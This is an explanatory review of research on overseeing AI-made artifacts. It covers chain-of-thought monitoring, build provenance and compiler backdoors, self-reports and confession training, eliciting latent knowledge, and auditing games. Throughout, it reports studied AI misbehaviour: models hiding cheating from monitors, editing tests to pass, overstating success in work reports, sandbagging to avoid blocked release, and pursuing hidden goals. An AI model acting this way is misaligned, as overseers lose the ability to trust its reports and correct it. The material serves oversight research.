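An overseer with a single bridge has one result instead of 10,000, so they can't trace a bad step this way. They can instead make the AI stop for approval after certain steps, such as listing the loads and assigning a category to each joint. An engineer looking only at a list of joints and categories is much more likely to catch the bad weld. Emadi finds that inspections should be evenly spaced if every stage obscures the evidence equally, and closer together where evidence is lost fastest.

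### What written reasoning reveals

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reading this reasoning helps to catch cheating. Their model had learned during training to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests could run. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cheats, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%, often because the model had written down its plan.

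*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which covers models that run the same layers several times, also reports that monitors do much worse when they see only actions. In several examples, a small model's reasoning made clear how a hint had affected it, but its final answer left this out.

Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that the model would lose points for reasoning about cheating. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it in its reasoning. An overseer who reads the reasoning to detect cheating should therefore be careful about using the verdicts in training, since this can remove the evidence the overseer relies on.

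A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it isn't a full account of what happened inside the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes *faithfulness* (whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning) from *monitorability* (whether someone can use the text to tell if the model is doing something dangerous). A model can lose monitorability by reasoning in a form nobody can read or by not writing its reasoning down.

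*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses one requirement mathematically. If X is the task, Z the reasoning and O the output, I(Z; O | X) measures how much Z reveals about O to someone who already knows X. If an AI writes the same paragraph about safety for every bridge, this quantity is zero, so reading the paragraph can't help the overseer predict the design.

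Models also leave things out of their written reasoning, even when they need that reasoning to reach the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to diagnose thyroid disease from patient records. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without writing out its reasoning, so it couldn't have settled on the answer first and made up the reasoning afterwards. They then removed one item from a record and measured how often the model was still right.

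Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with an item and 40% without it. At least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, must then depend on the item:

R = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20

For the reasoning to be a good guide, it should cite the item as a reason in at least 20% of the correct answers. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and a query about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never cited either as a reason.

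These results come from harmless tasks and from models with at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Bürger and colleagues also suspect that an influence would appear in the written reasoning if the model needed many consecutive steps to work it out. That would fit with Baker and colleagues' results, because planning a cheat can take several steps, while a patient's sex can affect a diagnosis without the model reasoning about it. By the same logic, a plan to hide an extra circuit in a chip is more likely to appear in the reasoning than the choice of a wrong weld category.

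OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in its GPT-6 Astra model. If a model's written reasoning describes a cheat, an overseer can still treat that as strong evidence against the artifact. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence for the artifact, and how strong it is may vary between models.

### From source code to program

Overseers usually read source code, but customers run the program compiled from it, and someone can tamper with the program in between. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had done this to SolarWinds, a company that sells network software. Malware on the company's build server replaced a source file while the compiler was running and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds then sent the program to thousands of customers with a genuine signature, which confirmed only who had released it.

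*Reproducible builds* make this kind of tampering detectable. Developers remove everything that varies between compilations, such as the time and the order in which the computer lists files. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools then gets the same program, bit for bit. An overseer can do this on a separate machine and compare the hashes of the two programs. If SolarWinds' customers had been able to do this, they would have found that the program they compiled differed from the one SolarWinds shipped.

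*Signed build provenance* takes less work. The service that compiles the program signs a statement giving the program's hash, the version of the source and the build instructions it followed. The overseer can check the signature in seconds, but has to trust the service, because an attacker who controls it can sign a false statement.

Both methods assume that the compiler can be trusted. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears in no source code. He described a compiler with two additions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it puts both additions into the new version. The attacker can then delete the additions from the compiler's source, and every later version will still contain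 them. Rebuilding the program on another machine doesn't help if that machine uses the same compiler.

David Wheeler's answer is *diverse double-compiling*, which requires a second compiler from somewhere else. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, made by compiling its own source code s with itself, and T is the second compiler. The overseer takes two steps:

1. Compile s with T to get a compiler P₁.
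2. Compile s with P₁ to get a compiler P₂.

P₁ won't be identical to A, because T translates code in its own way. But P₁ came from the same source, so if A hasn't been tampered with, the two should produce the same output from the same input. P₂ should therefore match A bit for bit. If A has Thompson's additions, P₂ won't have them, and the comparison will reveal the difference. T doesn't have to be a good compiler, or even free of backdoors, as long as it doesn't contain one that affects this comparison. The method also requires the compiler to give the same output every time. Wheeler used it successfully on GCC, a widely used compiler, and on a small compiler that contained a deliberate backdoor.

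An overseer can use these methods to establish that a program was built from particular source code, but that code may still be bad. In 2024 a maintainer of xz Utils, a popular compression tool, turned out to have planted a backdoor in it. The maintainer had hidden most of the backdoor in what looked like test data and put the script that activated it only in the released source archive. Anyone who compiled that archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the project's public repository would have revealed the extra script, but if the script had been in the repository too, only someone who understood it could have found the problem.

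An overseer who receives a codebase from an AI is in that last position, because the AI wrote the source. The same is true of the chip if the AI put the extra circuit in the design that the layout came from.

### What to keep

The program that runs the AI should write the log, and the AI should have no way to change it. The program can make later changes detectable by including in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry, and they would have to recalculate every later hash to hide the change. The overseer can catch even that by keeping a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. Hashing protects only what the program recorded, so the program should record every action automatically.

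Jarmak recommends keeping the original record after summarizing it, because details missing from the summary would otherwise be lost. She also ties each test verdict to the exact versions of the artifact, the tests and the environment. Otherwise an AI could change the program after it passes the tests, and the overseer would have a passing result that applies only to the earlier version.

| What to record | Bridge | Chip | Codebase |
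|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI received | The brief, site measurements and design codes | The specification, licensed circuit blocks and factory rules | The instructions, existing code and libraries |
| Choices to check separately | The category of each joint and the table it came from | The purpose of each block, and everything that can switch off memory protection | The origin of each new routine, and each new library |
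| Discarded attempts | Every simulation, including those the design failed | Every simulation and layout attempt, with its settings | Every test run, including repeats |
| Checks | The software, its inputs and the calculations a second team repeated | The test inputs, theorems and assumptions | The versions of the tests, and any that the AI changed or skipped |
| The route to the final product | The version of the drawings sent to the contractor | The design files and tools that produced the layout | The source version, compiler and signed build provenance |

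Nobody will read the whole record. Kirgis and colleagues suggest deciding what to look for before starting, because that determines which mistakes in the search matter. When an overseer is looking for something rare and serious, such as an AI that deleted a failing test, the search should mainly avoid missing a real case, since false alarms take only a moment to dismiss. The overseer also needs the AI's full instructions, because the client may have asked it to delete the test.

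Even a complete log contains only the model's inputs and outputs. The model does billions of calculations to produce each word or number, and the log doesn't record them. If the model chooses the category for the bad weld during those calculations, the log will show the category and perhaps a plausible reason, but not how the model chose it.

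## Asking the AI to report on its own work

An overseer who can't find the reason for a choice in the log can ask the AI. Coding agents already end most jobs with a *report*, their own account of what they did, and many developers rely on it because they don't follow each step.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. The paper also examined 339 claims that agents withdrew when users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every command it was meant to run, and the user discovered this only when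 the same errors came back.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), AI systems built other AI agents and reported on the result. Nine reports lacked support in the record, and all nine claimed the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

Agents also leave skipped work out of their reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files in its report.

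Agents disclose much more about their work when asked specific questions than they do in their reports. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents 4,799 questions about the state of their work on 37 coding tasks. The agents could answer 93.6% of them, while readers who had only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%. However, the overseer still has to think of the questions.

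### Paying for an informative report

Christiano considered training the AI to volunteer such information. The AI outputs an artifact and a report, and its reward is

B + λ·Info

Here B is the overseer's score for the artifact after reading the report, Info measures how much the overseer learns about the artifact from the report, and λ (lambda) is the weight given to Info. For an AI that writes novels, Taylor and colleagues suggest the report could list the books the novel refers to or copies from. They want the report to be as informative as possible even when this lowers the novel's score.

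Some invented numbers show why the sum can fail. Original work scores 0.7, and its report has an Info of 0.2 because there is little to reveal. Copying scores 0.1 with an Info of 1 if the AI discloses it, and 0.9 with an Info of 0 if the AI conceals it.

| | B | Info | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 0.9 | Reward if λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
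| Disclosed copying | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Concealed copying | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Original work earns more than concealed copying only if 0.7 + 0.2λ > 0.9, so λ must exceed 1. It earns more than disclosed copying only if 0.7 + 0.2λ > 0.1 + λ, so λ must be below 0.75. No value of λ satisfies both, so the AI always does best by copying. It earns more by hiding the copying when λ is below 0.8 and by admitting it when λ is above 0.8.

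The sum works for some sets of numbers. If the report on original work had an Info of 0.3, any λ between about 0.67 and 0.86 would make original work the best choice. But a developer would have to know these numbers in advance, and they are likely to differ from task to task.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured a similar conflict by training two small models to judge Python functions. A model could answer "correct" for an unchecked reward of b, or answer "buggy" and supply an input meant to expose the bug, for a reward of r if it did. If a fraction p of these inputs worked, honestly reporting a bug in a faulty function earned pr on average. One model started with p = 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b for honest reports to earn more than answering "correct".

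Well below that threshold, the models learned to call buggy programs correct. When pr was three times b, they reported too many bugs and called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct. When pr was twice b, they recognised correct programs about as often as before training, so a range of rewards worked. This range was easy to misjudge because, in runs just above the threshold, honesty fell almost to zero before recovering. The models were judging other people's code, so they had no flaws of their own to hide.

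### Training the artifact and the report separately

Christiano also considered a repair that trains the artifact only for B and the report only for Info. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters along a *gradient*, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. If the AI writes an artifact y and then a report r, the training procedure estimates this direction by averaging the following expression over many attempts:

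∇log P(y) × (B + λ·Info) + ∇log P(r | y) × (B + λ·Info)

The term ∇log P(y) is the direction that makes this artifact more probable, and ∇log P(r | y) is the direction that makes this report more probable once the artifact exists. The repair drops Info from the artifact's half and B from the report's half:

∇log P(y) × B + ∇log P(r | y) × λ·Info

In the copying example, an AI that has already copied now earns more for its report if it discloses the copying, whatever this does to B. The overseer reads the report before scoring the artifact, so a copied artifact scores 0.1 and an original one scores 0.7. Training then favours original work for any positive λ.

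Christiano doubted this repair, and there are good reasons to. The shortened expression is generally not the gradient of any single quantity, so nothing guarantees that training will reach a good result. Both halves of the expression also adjust the same parameters, so a change that improves the artifact's score may make the reports less candid.

Training would still favour any flaw that the reports miss. If the reports disclose a fraction q of copies, copying earns 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) on average, which is more than 0.7 when q is below 0.25. The reports could fall short of even this low threshold, because q may vary with the method of copying, and training would move the AI towards the method it is worst at describing.

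*Split Personality Training* (2026) removes part of the interference by putting an honest reporter in an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change the artifact, but later training of the main model could still make its work harder for the reporter to describe.

### An overseer who learns from each explanation

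Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposes changing the overseer instead. The overseer scores each artifact before reading its explanation, but remembers the explanations of earlier artifacts. The AI also earns a reward for its explanation, but only for information that is new to the overseer.

Suppose the AI copies a novel and disguises it with a rewriting rule. The first time, the disguise fools the overseer, who gives the novel a reward of 0.9 and the AI another 1 for explaining the rule. When the AI uses the rule again, the overseer recognises it, gives the novel 0.1 and gives no reward for repeating the explanation. The AI has no reason to keep the rule secret for later use, because training treats each artifact as a separate task.

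This works only if an explanation helps the overseer with other artifacts. "I copied this book" helps the overseer recognise only one book in a library of a million. If the AI explains its rewriting rule, the overseer can recognise every copy made with it. In the chip example, knowing the 128-bit sequence that triggers one backdoor doesn't help the overseer find the sequence that triggers another. Saunders acknowledges that his method doesn't help with deceptions that the AI can't explain in general terms.

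He also expected training to be much harder, since each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once. An AI may also learn a deception some time before it can explain the deception well enough for the overseer to follow. During that time the AI has nothing to gain by hiding the deception, but the overseer still can't detect it.

If λ is 1, the AI also has a reason to keep inventing new tricks until it runs out, because a new trick with a good explanation earns 1.9, while original work earns at most 0.9. A developer might accept this during training if nobody uses the artifacts, but a firm about to build the bridge could not.

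### What form the report should take

A list of books would reveal plagiarism but not a message hidden in a picture. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that could commit both offences and a third that nobody had considered. They asked what kind of report would be open-ended enough to reveal all three, but had no answer.

In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders sketched an experiment in which an AI has to remove a sensitive fact from some data, such as each patient's sex from a set of medical records. The AI is also rewarded for keeping that fact recoverable, and it trains a decoder to recover it. The decoder is the obvious form for the AI's report, because the overseer can run it and measure how much of the fact remains. The AI chooses how much random noise to add to the copy of the decoder it hands over, so the experimenter can measure how honest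 it is. Saunders reported no results.

A decoder works well as a report because the experimenter has already decided what offence to look for, but it would be useless for detecting copying. A report in ordinary language can describe any offence, but someone then has to judge whether it is honest and complete.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the developer asks a model, after it has answered, for a three-part *confession* in ordinary language. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether the answer satisfied each one, and lists its uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalised for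 admitting that it cheated.

The reward model has no answer key, so a model could in principle lie to it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually easier than lying. If a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, training will favour the cheat. But a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so, and the judge only has to verify that. If the judge accepts a false denial half the time and an honest confession more often than that, the model does best by confessing.

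OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts and broken instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it did so in 80% of answers, it would have failed to confess about one violation in 18, but if it did so in 20%, more than one in five.

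In another experiment, OpenAI used a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge caught fewer violations as training went on. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly all of its violations. This supports the argument that confessing is easier than lying. But there was no comparison model trained only on the letters, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding the confessions.

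Barak and colleagues later analysed a newer training run, which made the model more likely to state plainly that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. But the results seemed to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. The model had a reason to do badly, because its instructions warned that a score above 50% would prevent its release. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't give this reason, which may matter more to an overseer than the answers.

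A model can also learn to confess from much simpler examples. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then stated truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more, and told it never to reveal the goal. When questioned, the trained model admitted to having a secret goal almost every time, with an F1 score of 0.98, while GPT-4.1 without this training never did.

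The trained model pursued its secret goals as often as before. These goals were written in its instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would report a goal it had learned during training.

Some models confess to things they don't do. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about habits it hadn't been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself. On four such habits, it confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. An overseer should measure how often a model confesses falsely before treating its confession as proof of a flaw.

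### What changed between 2016 and the confessions

Like Christiano's repair, OpenAI's method trains the artifact and the report for different goals, but the overseer uses the report differently.

| | B + λ·Info | Separate gradients | Generalizing explanations | Confessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the report earns a reward for | Informing the overseer and raising B | Informing the overseer | New information | Honesty and completeness |
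| Effect of disclosure on the artifact's score | Lowers it | Lowers it | Lowers the scores of similar artifacts later | None |
| Best choice in the copying example | Copying, hidden or disclosed depending on λ | Original work, if the reports disclose over a quarter of copies | New kinds of copying until they run out | Copying, with a confession |

If the overseer rewards honesty instead of information, an AI that truthfully reports "I copied nothing" can earn full marks for its confession, so it has no reason to copy just to have something to admit. But the AI still does best by copying. If a perfect confession is worth 1, original work earns 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 and copying earns 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

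A firm that buys a codebase can reject it after reading that the compression routine is copied. But if a developer lets that rejection lower the model's reward, the model has a reason to hide the next copy, unless a penalty for concealment outweighs the gain.

An AI can also report a problem instead of behaving badly, if it has the chance early enough. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models coding problems with faulty tests, such as ones that rejected correct solutions. The models cheated in 23.6% of runs, by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the tests. Without any extra training, the rate fell to 15.0% when the models had a tool for reporting faulty tests, 9.7% when they had a written policy against cheating, and 5.3% when they had both.

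With both measures in place, the models solved about as many problems as before, and they never cheated in runs where they used the tool. All the remaining cheating came from two Gemini models. The study used only nine faulty problems and left out models that rarely cheated, so these rates may not apply elsewhere. The tool is also better suited to an honest AI that meets an obstacle than to one trying to hide a backdoor.

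### What an honest report can contain

Even a perfectly honest AI can report only what it knows and can express. OpenAI found that almost all the missing confessions came from confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake. An AI that took the weld's strength from the wrong table without noticing would honestly report that every joint met the standard.

Barak and colleagues also concede that a model may answer only the questions people know to ask. Letting the model write its own list of instructions helps with Taylor and colleagues' third offence only if the model recognises that the unwritten part of the intended standard forbids that offence.

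The argument for confessions requires the judge to accept honest confessions more often than false denials, which may not hold for deliberate flaws. Suppose a judge recognises one copy in ten and so accepts 90% of false denials. A confession that names the source is easy to check, so the judge might accept 99% of those, and confessing would still earn more reward. For the chip's backdoor, the judge would accept almost every false denial and every confession that included the trigger. Both would earn about the same reward, so training on such cases wouldn't teach the AI to confess. Its honesty would have to carry over from tasks where the judge can catch a lie, as it did from Li and colleagues' factual questions to secret goals.

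An overseer can test parts of a report without trusting the AI. For example, the overseer can check a claim that all tests passed against the process record. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that makes such comparisons, and its average F1 score across faithful and unfaithful reports was 0.93. But a process record can't confirm "I know of no backdoor", because that is a claim about what the AI knows. The AI may still have the knowledge when its report is false. In a logic puzzle task by Bottman and Oblomkov, a probe could read the right answer from a model's internal activity even after the model had been trained to give the wrong one.

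## Finding out what the model knows from its internals

If the model still contains the knowledge when its report is false, the overseer could look for it there. A language model turns its text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and each layer calculates new lists from the previous ones. The overseer wants to use these numbers to find out everything the AI knows that affects the artifact's value. An overseer who could do this, and who used that knowledge to judge the artifact correctly, would have solved Christiano's problem.

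### What it means to know everything the model knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define such an overseer. He compares a system A, which answers questions, with a computation C, which here is the AI being judged. People can find out what A believes by asking it, but they have to work out C's beliefs from how it behaves, because C might answer dishonestly or not answer questions at all.

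There are several ways to find out what a model knows. Someone could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it considers strong. Or they could ask how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 if the number hadn't been prime, it "knows" in some sense that the number is prime.

Different methods of interpreting the same program can attribute different beliefs to it, and a commenter objected that the interpreter is then deciding what the program believes. Christiano doesn't claim there is one right answer. He requires A to do at least as well as the beliefs produced by every reasonable method, where a reasonable method doesn't do the hard work itself. For example, a program that prints "120 years" for every bridge doesn't know how long the one bridge that lasts 120 years will stand,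 because someone else would have to work out which bridge that was.

Christiano also had to define "better informed". A can't be closer to the truth on every question, since learning a true fact can make some estimates worse. An engineer who discovers that the steel is stronger than expected will raise the estimated life of the bridge, which moves it further from the truth if a weld is bad. Christiano therefore defines the term by whom an observer would trust. Let E₁ be A's estimates, E₂ the estimates ascribed to C, and E the observer's own. A *dominates* C if, for every quantity X and every simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of estimates,

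E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Suppose the observer learns that A's estimate of a weld's life is 16 years and C's is 120. If A dominates C, the observer should expect about 16 years. A is *ascription universal* if it dominates every computation C when given somewhat more computing power than C and perhaps access to C's workings.

With such an overseer, the reward would track the true value as far as the observer can tell, because the observer trusts the overseer's estimate of that value whatever the AI believes. In one of Christiano's examples, the AI proposes a computer design with a backdoor. If the backdoor would work, the overseer knows about it.

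The definition depends on who the observer is. A client who knows that a quarry will soon open beside the bridge can't fully trust an overseer who doesn't know this. C could also fool A by luck, by making an unjustified guess that turns out to be right. Christiano thought that none of the practical systems he listed would be universal without further ideas, so the definition is still a goal for researchers rather than a method an overseer can use.

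One objection is that the model may not contain the relevant knowledge. Suppose someone replaces a deceptive AI with a huge table of the answers it would have given. The table contains only the answers, not the reasoning behind them, so an overseer could know everything in it and still approve the deceptive ones. The table of memorised cheats in the oracle game was similar.

Christiano replied that the overseer has to dominate the process that produced the table. His definition allows for this, because C can be a whole training process. In one version, the overseer's AI assistants train alongside the model and can see its parameters and activations throughout. This answers the objection in principle, but the requirement is much harder to meet for an overseer who receives only the finished model. If earlier reviewers kept approving cheap welds, training may have left the AI with a habit of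 choosing them, and its activations may not represent the fact that they crack.

### A crack that no inspector would see

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) took up a narrower version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. People then choose a plan whose predicted video looks good. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can look as good as one that stops a thief. But the AI probably couldn't predict the video from a tampered camera without working out that someone would tamper with it.

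The same could happen with a bridge. Suppose a model predicts the inspection photographs and vibration readings for each design, and an engineer chooses the design whose predicted results look best. In one design, a crack will grow from the root of a weld inside a closed steel box. The photographs will show clean paint, and the vibration will change too little for an inspector to notice. If the model predicts that small change correctly, something in its calculations probably represents the crack.

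The developer could add a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that uses these calculations to answer questions such as "Is this joint cracked?" To train it, the developer needs joints whose condition people already know. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates what the model has calculated into human terms, so it answers that the joint is cracked. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the photographs and readings, so it answers that the joint is sound.

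If inspectors label 1,000 training joints correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator can both score 1,000, so the scores don't favour the direct translator. If the inspectors miss ten cracks, the human simulator repeats their mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990, so training favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

The direct translator may also be harder to learn. A person thinks about whether a joint is cracked, but the model may have only millions of numbers for the forces at different points in the steel. The reporter would have to discover which pattern of forces corresponds to a crack. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes this mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

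Christiano and colleagues think adding independent sensors is sensible, but they expect that a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool every sensor. They want a method that would work even then.

One idea was to penalise any reporter that still works when the developer attaches it to a different model that predicts the same photographs and readings. The human simulator would still work because it needs only the photographs and readings, whereas the direct translator depends on how one particular model represents steel and cracks. But a human simulator could escape the penalty by checking which model it is attached to and giving inconsistent answers for any model but the original.

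Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two proposals that would also penalise reporters that are easy to convert for use with other models. Both proposals fail if training produces a scrambled human simulator that is hard to convert, because the penalty then can't distinguish it from a direct translator. Obfuscated programs pose the same obstacle to finding backdoors.

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center said it could describe a case where every training strategy it had considered would fail, but it didn't claim that such cases would arise in practice. The worst case matters more when a reporter judges chips from a possible saboteur than when it helps an engineer look for honest mistakes, since a saboteur may have chosen the flaw because the reporter misses it.

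*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, turns the problem into tests using four text datasets, in which several measurements are meant to show whether something happened. In cases where every measurement looks good, a method has to distinguish real results from tampered measurements. On most of the datasets, the researchers' methods beat simple baselines but fell short of the best achievable score. For the bridge, the equivalent would be three strain gauges that all give normal readings, either because the deck is sound or because the control software has overwritten the readings.

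A newer kind of reporter is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that such a model did better than existing interpretability methods at finding secrets that other models had been trained to keep. The researchers knew the secrets, so they could check the answers. An overseer asking about an unknown crack can't check the answer this way, and has to hope that the reporter is still saying what the model knows.

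### Giving investigators a model with something to hide

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden trait, and another group, which doesn't know the trait, tries to find it. This tests the whole investigation, including whether people can make sense of what their tools show them.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and didn't find it. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, we can't tell from this result how much access to the model's internals helped them.

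The next game was harder because it included innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked investigators to find which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. (This is Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute, not Jessica Taylor of the 2016 agenda.) Two were sandbagging and three were honest. The team of three or four investigators had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when they could read the models' activations but not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when they could do both.

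They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would average 2.5. After the first phase, they gave each of the three honest models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers and trying different prompts | Missed a sandbagger and cast suspicion on honest models |
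| Probes that look for deception in the activations | Gave a correct warning about one sandbagger, but also false alarms |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but improved some honest models too |
| Training on other tests, or training the model not to refuse requests | Did not reliably remove or reveal sandbagging |
| Three further methods that read or disturb the activations, tried after the answers were known | Showed promise, without strong evidence that they would have won the game |

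The probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them, because it was hard to tell what a high reading meant or what reading to expect from an honest model. In the second phase, the team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking test where the other sandbagger underperformed. Later analysis indicated that this training would have exposed the sandbagger. The study had ten models across a practice game and the final game, and only one team of investigators, so Taylor and colleagues don't offer detection rates that an overseer could apply elsewhere.

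An overseer could try the most successful method on the bad weld by training a copy of the AI on one correctly designed joint, then asking the copy to design the bridge again. If the copy chose the right category, the AI may have known it all along. But the copy may also have learned something from the example, the same ambiguity that produced false alarms among the honest models.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested investigators on a much larger scale by using an AI agent in place of a human team. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It repeated each investigation 16 times with each set of tools.

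The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools had a second AI write many varied prompts and return the model's responses, which raised the rate to 51.6–58.0%. Tools that read or changed the activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

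Some tools found useful evidence, but the agent in this study, Claude Haiku 4.5, used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into the right guess. A more capable agent might use the tools better, so the figures are a poor measure of what the activations contain.

The agent also found different traits with different tools. When it could read transcripts from an automated series of test conversations, it identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, but a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect has reason to use more than one tool.

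Examining a model's internals can work very well when investigators know where to look. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break activations into signals called *features*, each ideally responding to one idea. The researchers gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. They ranked the features by how much more active they were in conversations that brought out the objective than in ordinary ones. In all six runs, the feature for the hidden objective came first. But the ranking required knowing which conversations would bring out the objective, and an overseer looking for an unknown backdoor lacks the equivalent knowledge.

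### From a trait of the model to a flaw in its work

Nearly all these investigators were looking for a trait of the model, which may show up in many conversations, but an overseer judging a chip layout wants to know whether that particular layout is flawed. Discovering that the AI tends to insert backdoors would be a good reason to reject the layout, but it wouldn't reveal where the backdoor is. Finding no such tendency wouldn't show that a bridge design is safe either, since an AI with no bad intentions can still choose the wrong weld.

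Even the results about traits may not carry over to models outside the laboratory. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually plant the hidden behaviour with narrow training, and that the results can vary greatly with how they do it. The paper adds that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviour also finds behaviour that arises naturally.

To learn about one artifact, the overseer needs the activations from when the AI was making it. The person running the AI doesn't have to store them all. If they keep the same parameters and a complete record of the text the model read and wrote, they can usually run that text through the model again and recalculate the activations closely enough. Someone can therefore return to the process record later with a better tool.

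The overseer could then train a probe to look for welds in the wrong category. Suppose it flags 90% of bad welds and 1% of sound ones, and a bridge has 2,000 welded joints, one of them bad. The probe would flag about 20 sound joints and probably the bad one. An engineer can recalculate 21 joints in far less time than 2,000, and the recalculation doesn't depend on the probe being right.

A false alarm therefore does less harm here than in the sandbagging game, where the team had no independent way to check a suspicious reading. An overseer judging a bridge design needs only a hint about where to look, which Christiano's overseer lacked.

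Something similar may work for the chip. If a feature that responds to memory protection is active while the AI designs the multiplier, a reviewer should ask what memory protection has to do with multiplying. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the multiplier sitting beside the circuit that controls memory, but the reviewer now has one block to study out of thousands.

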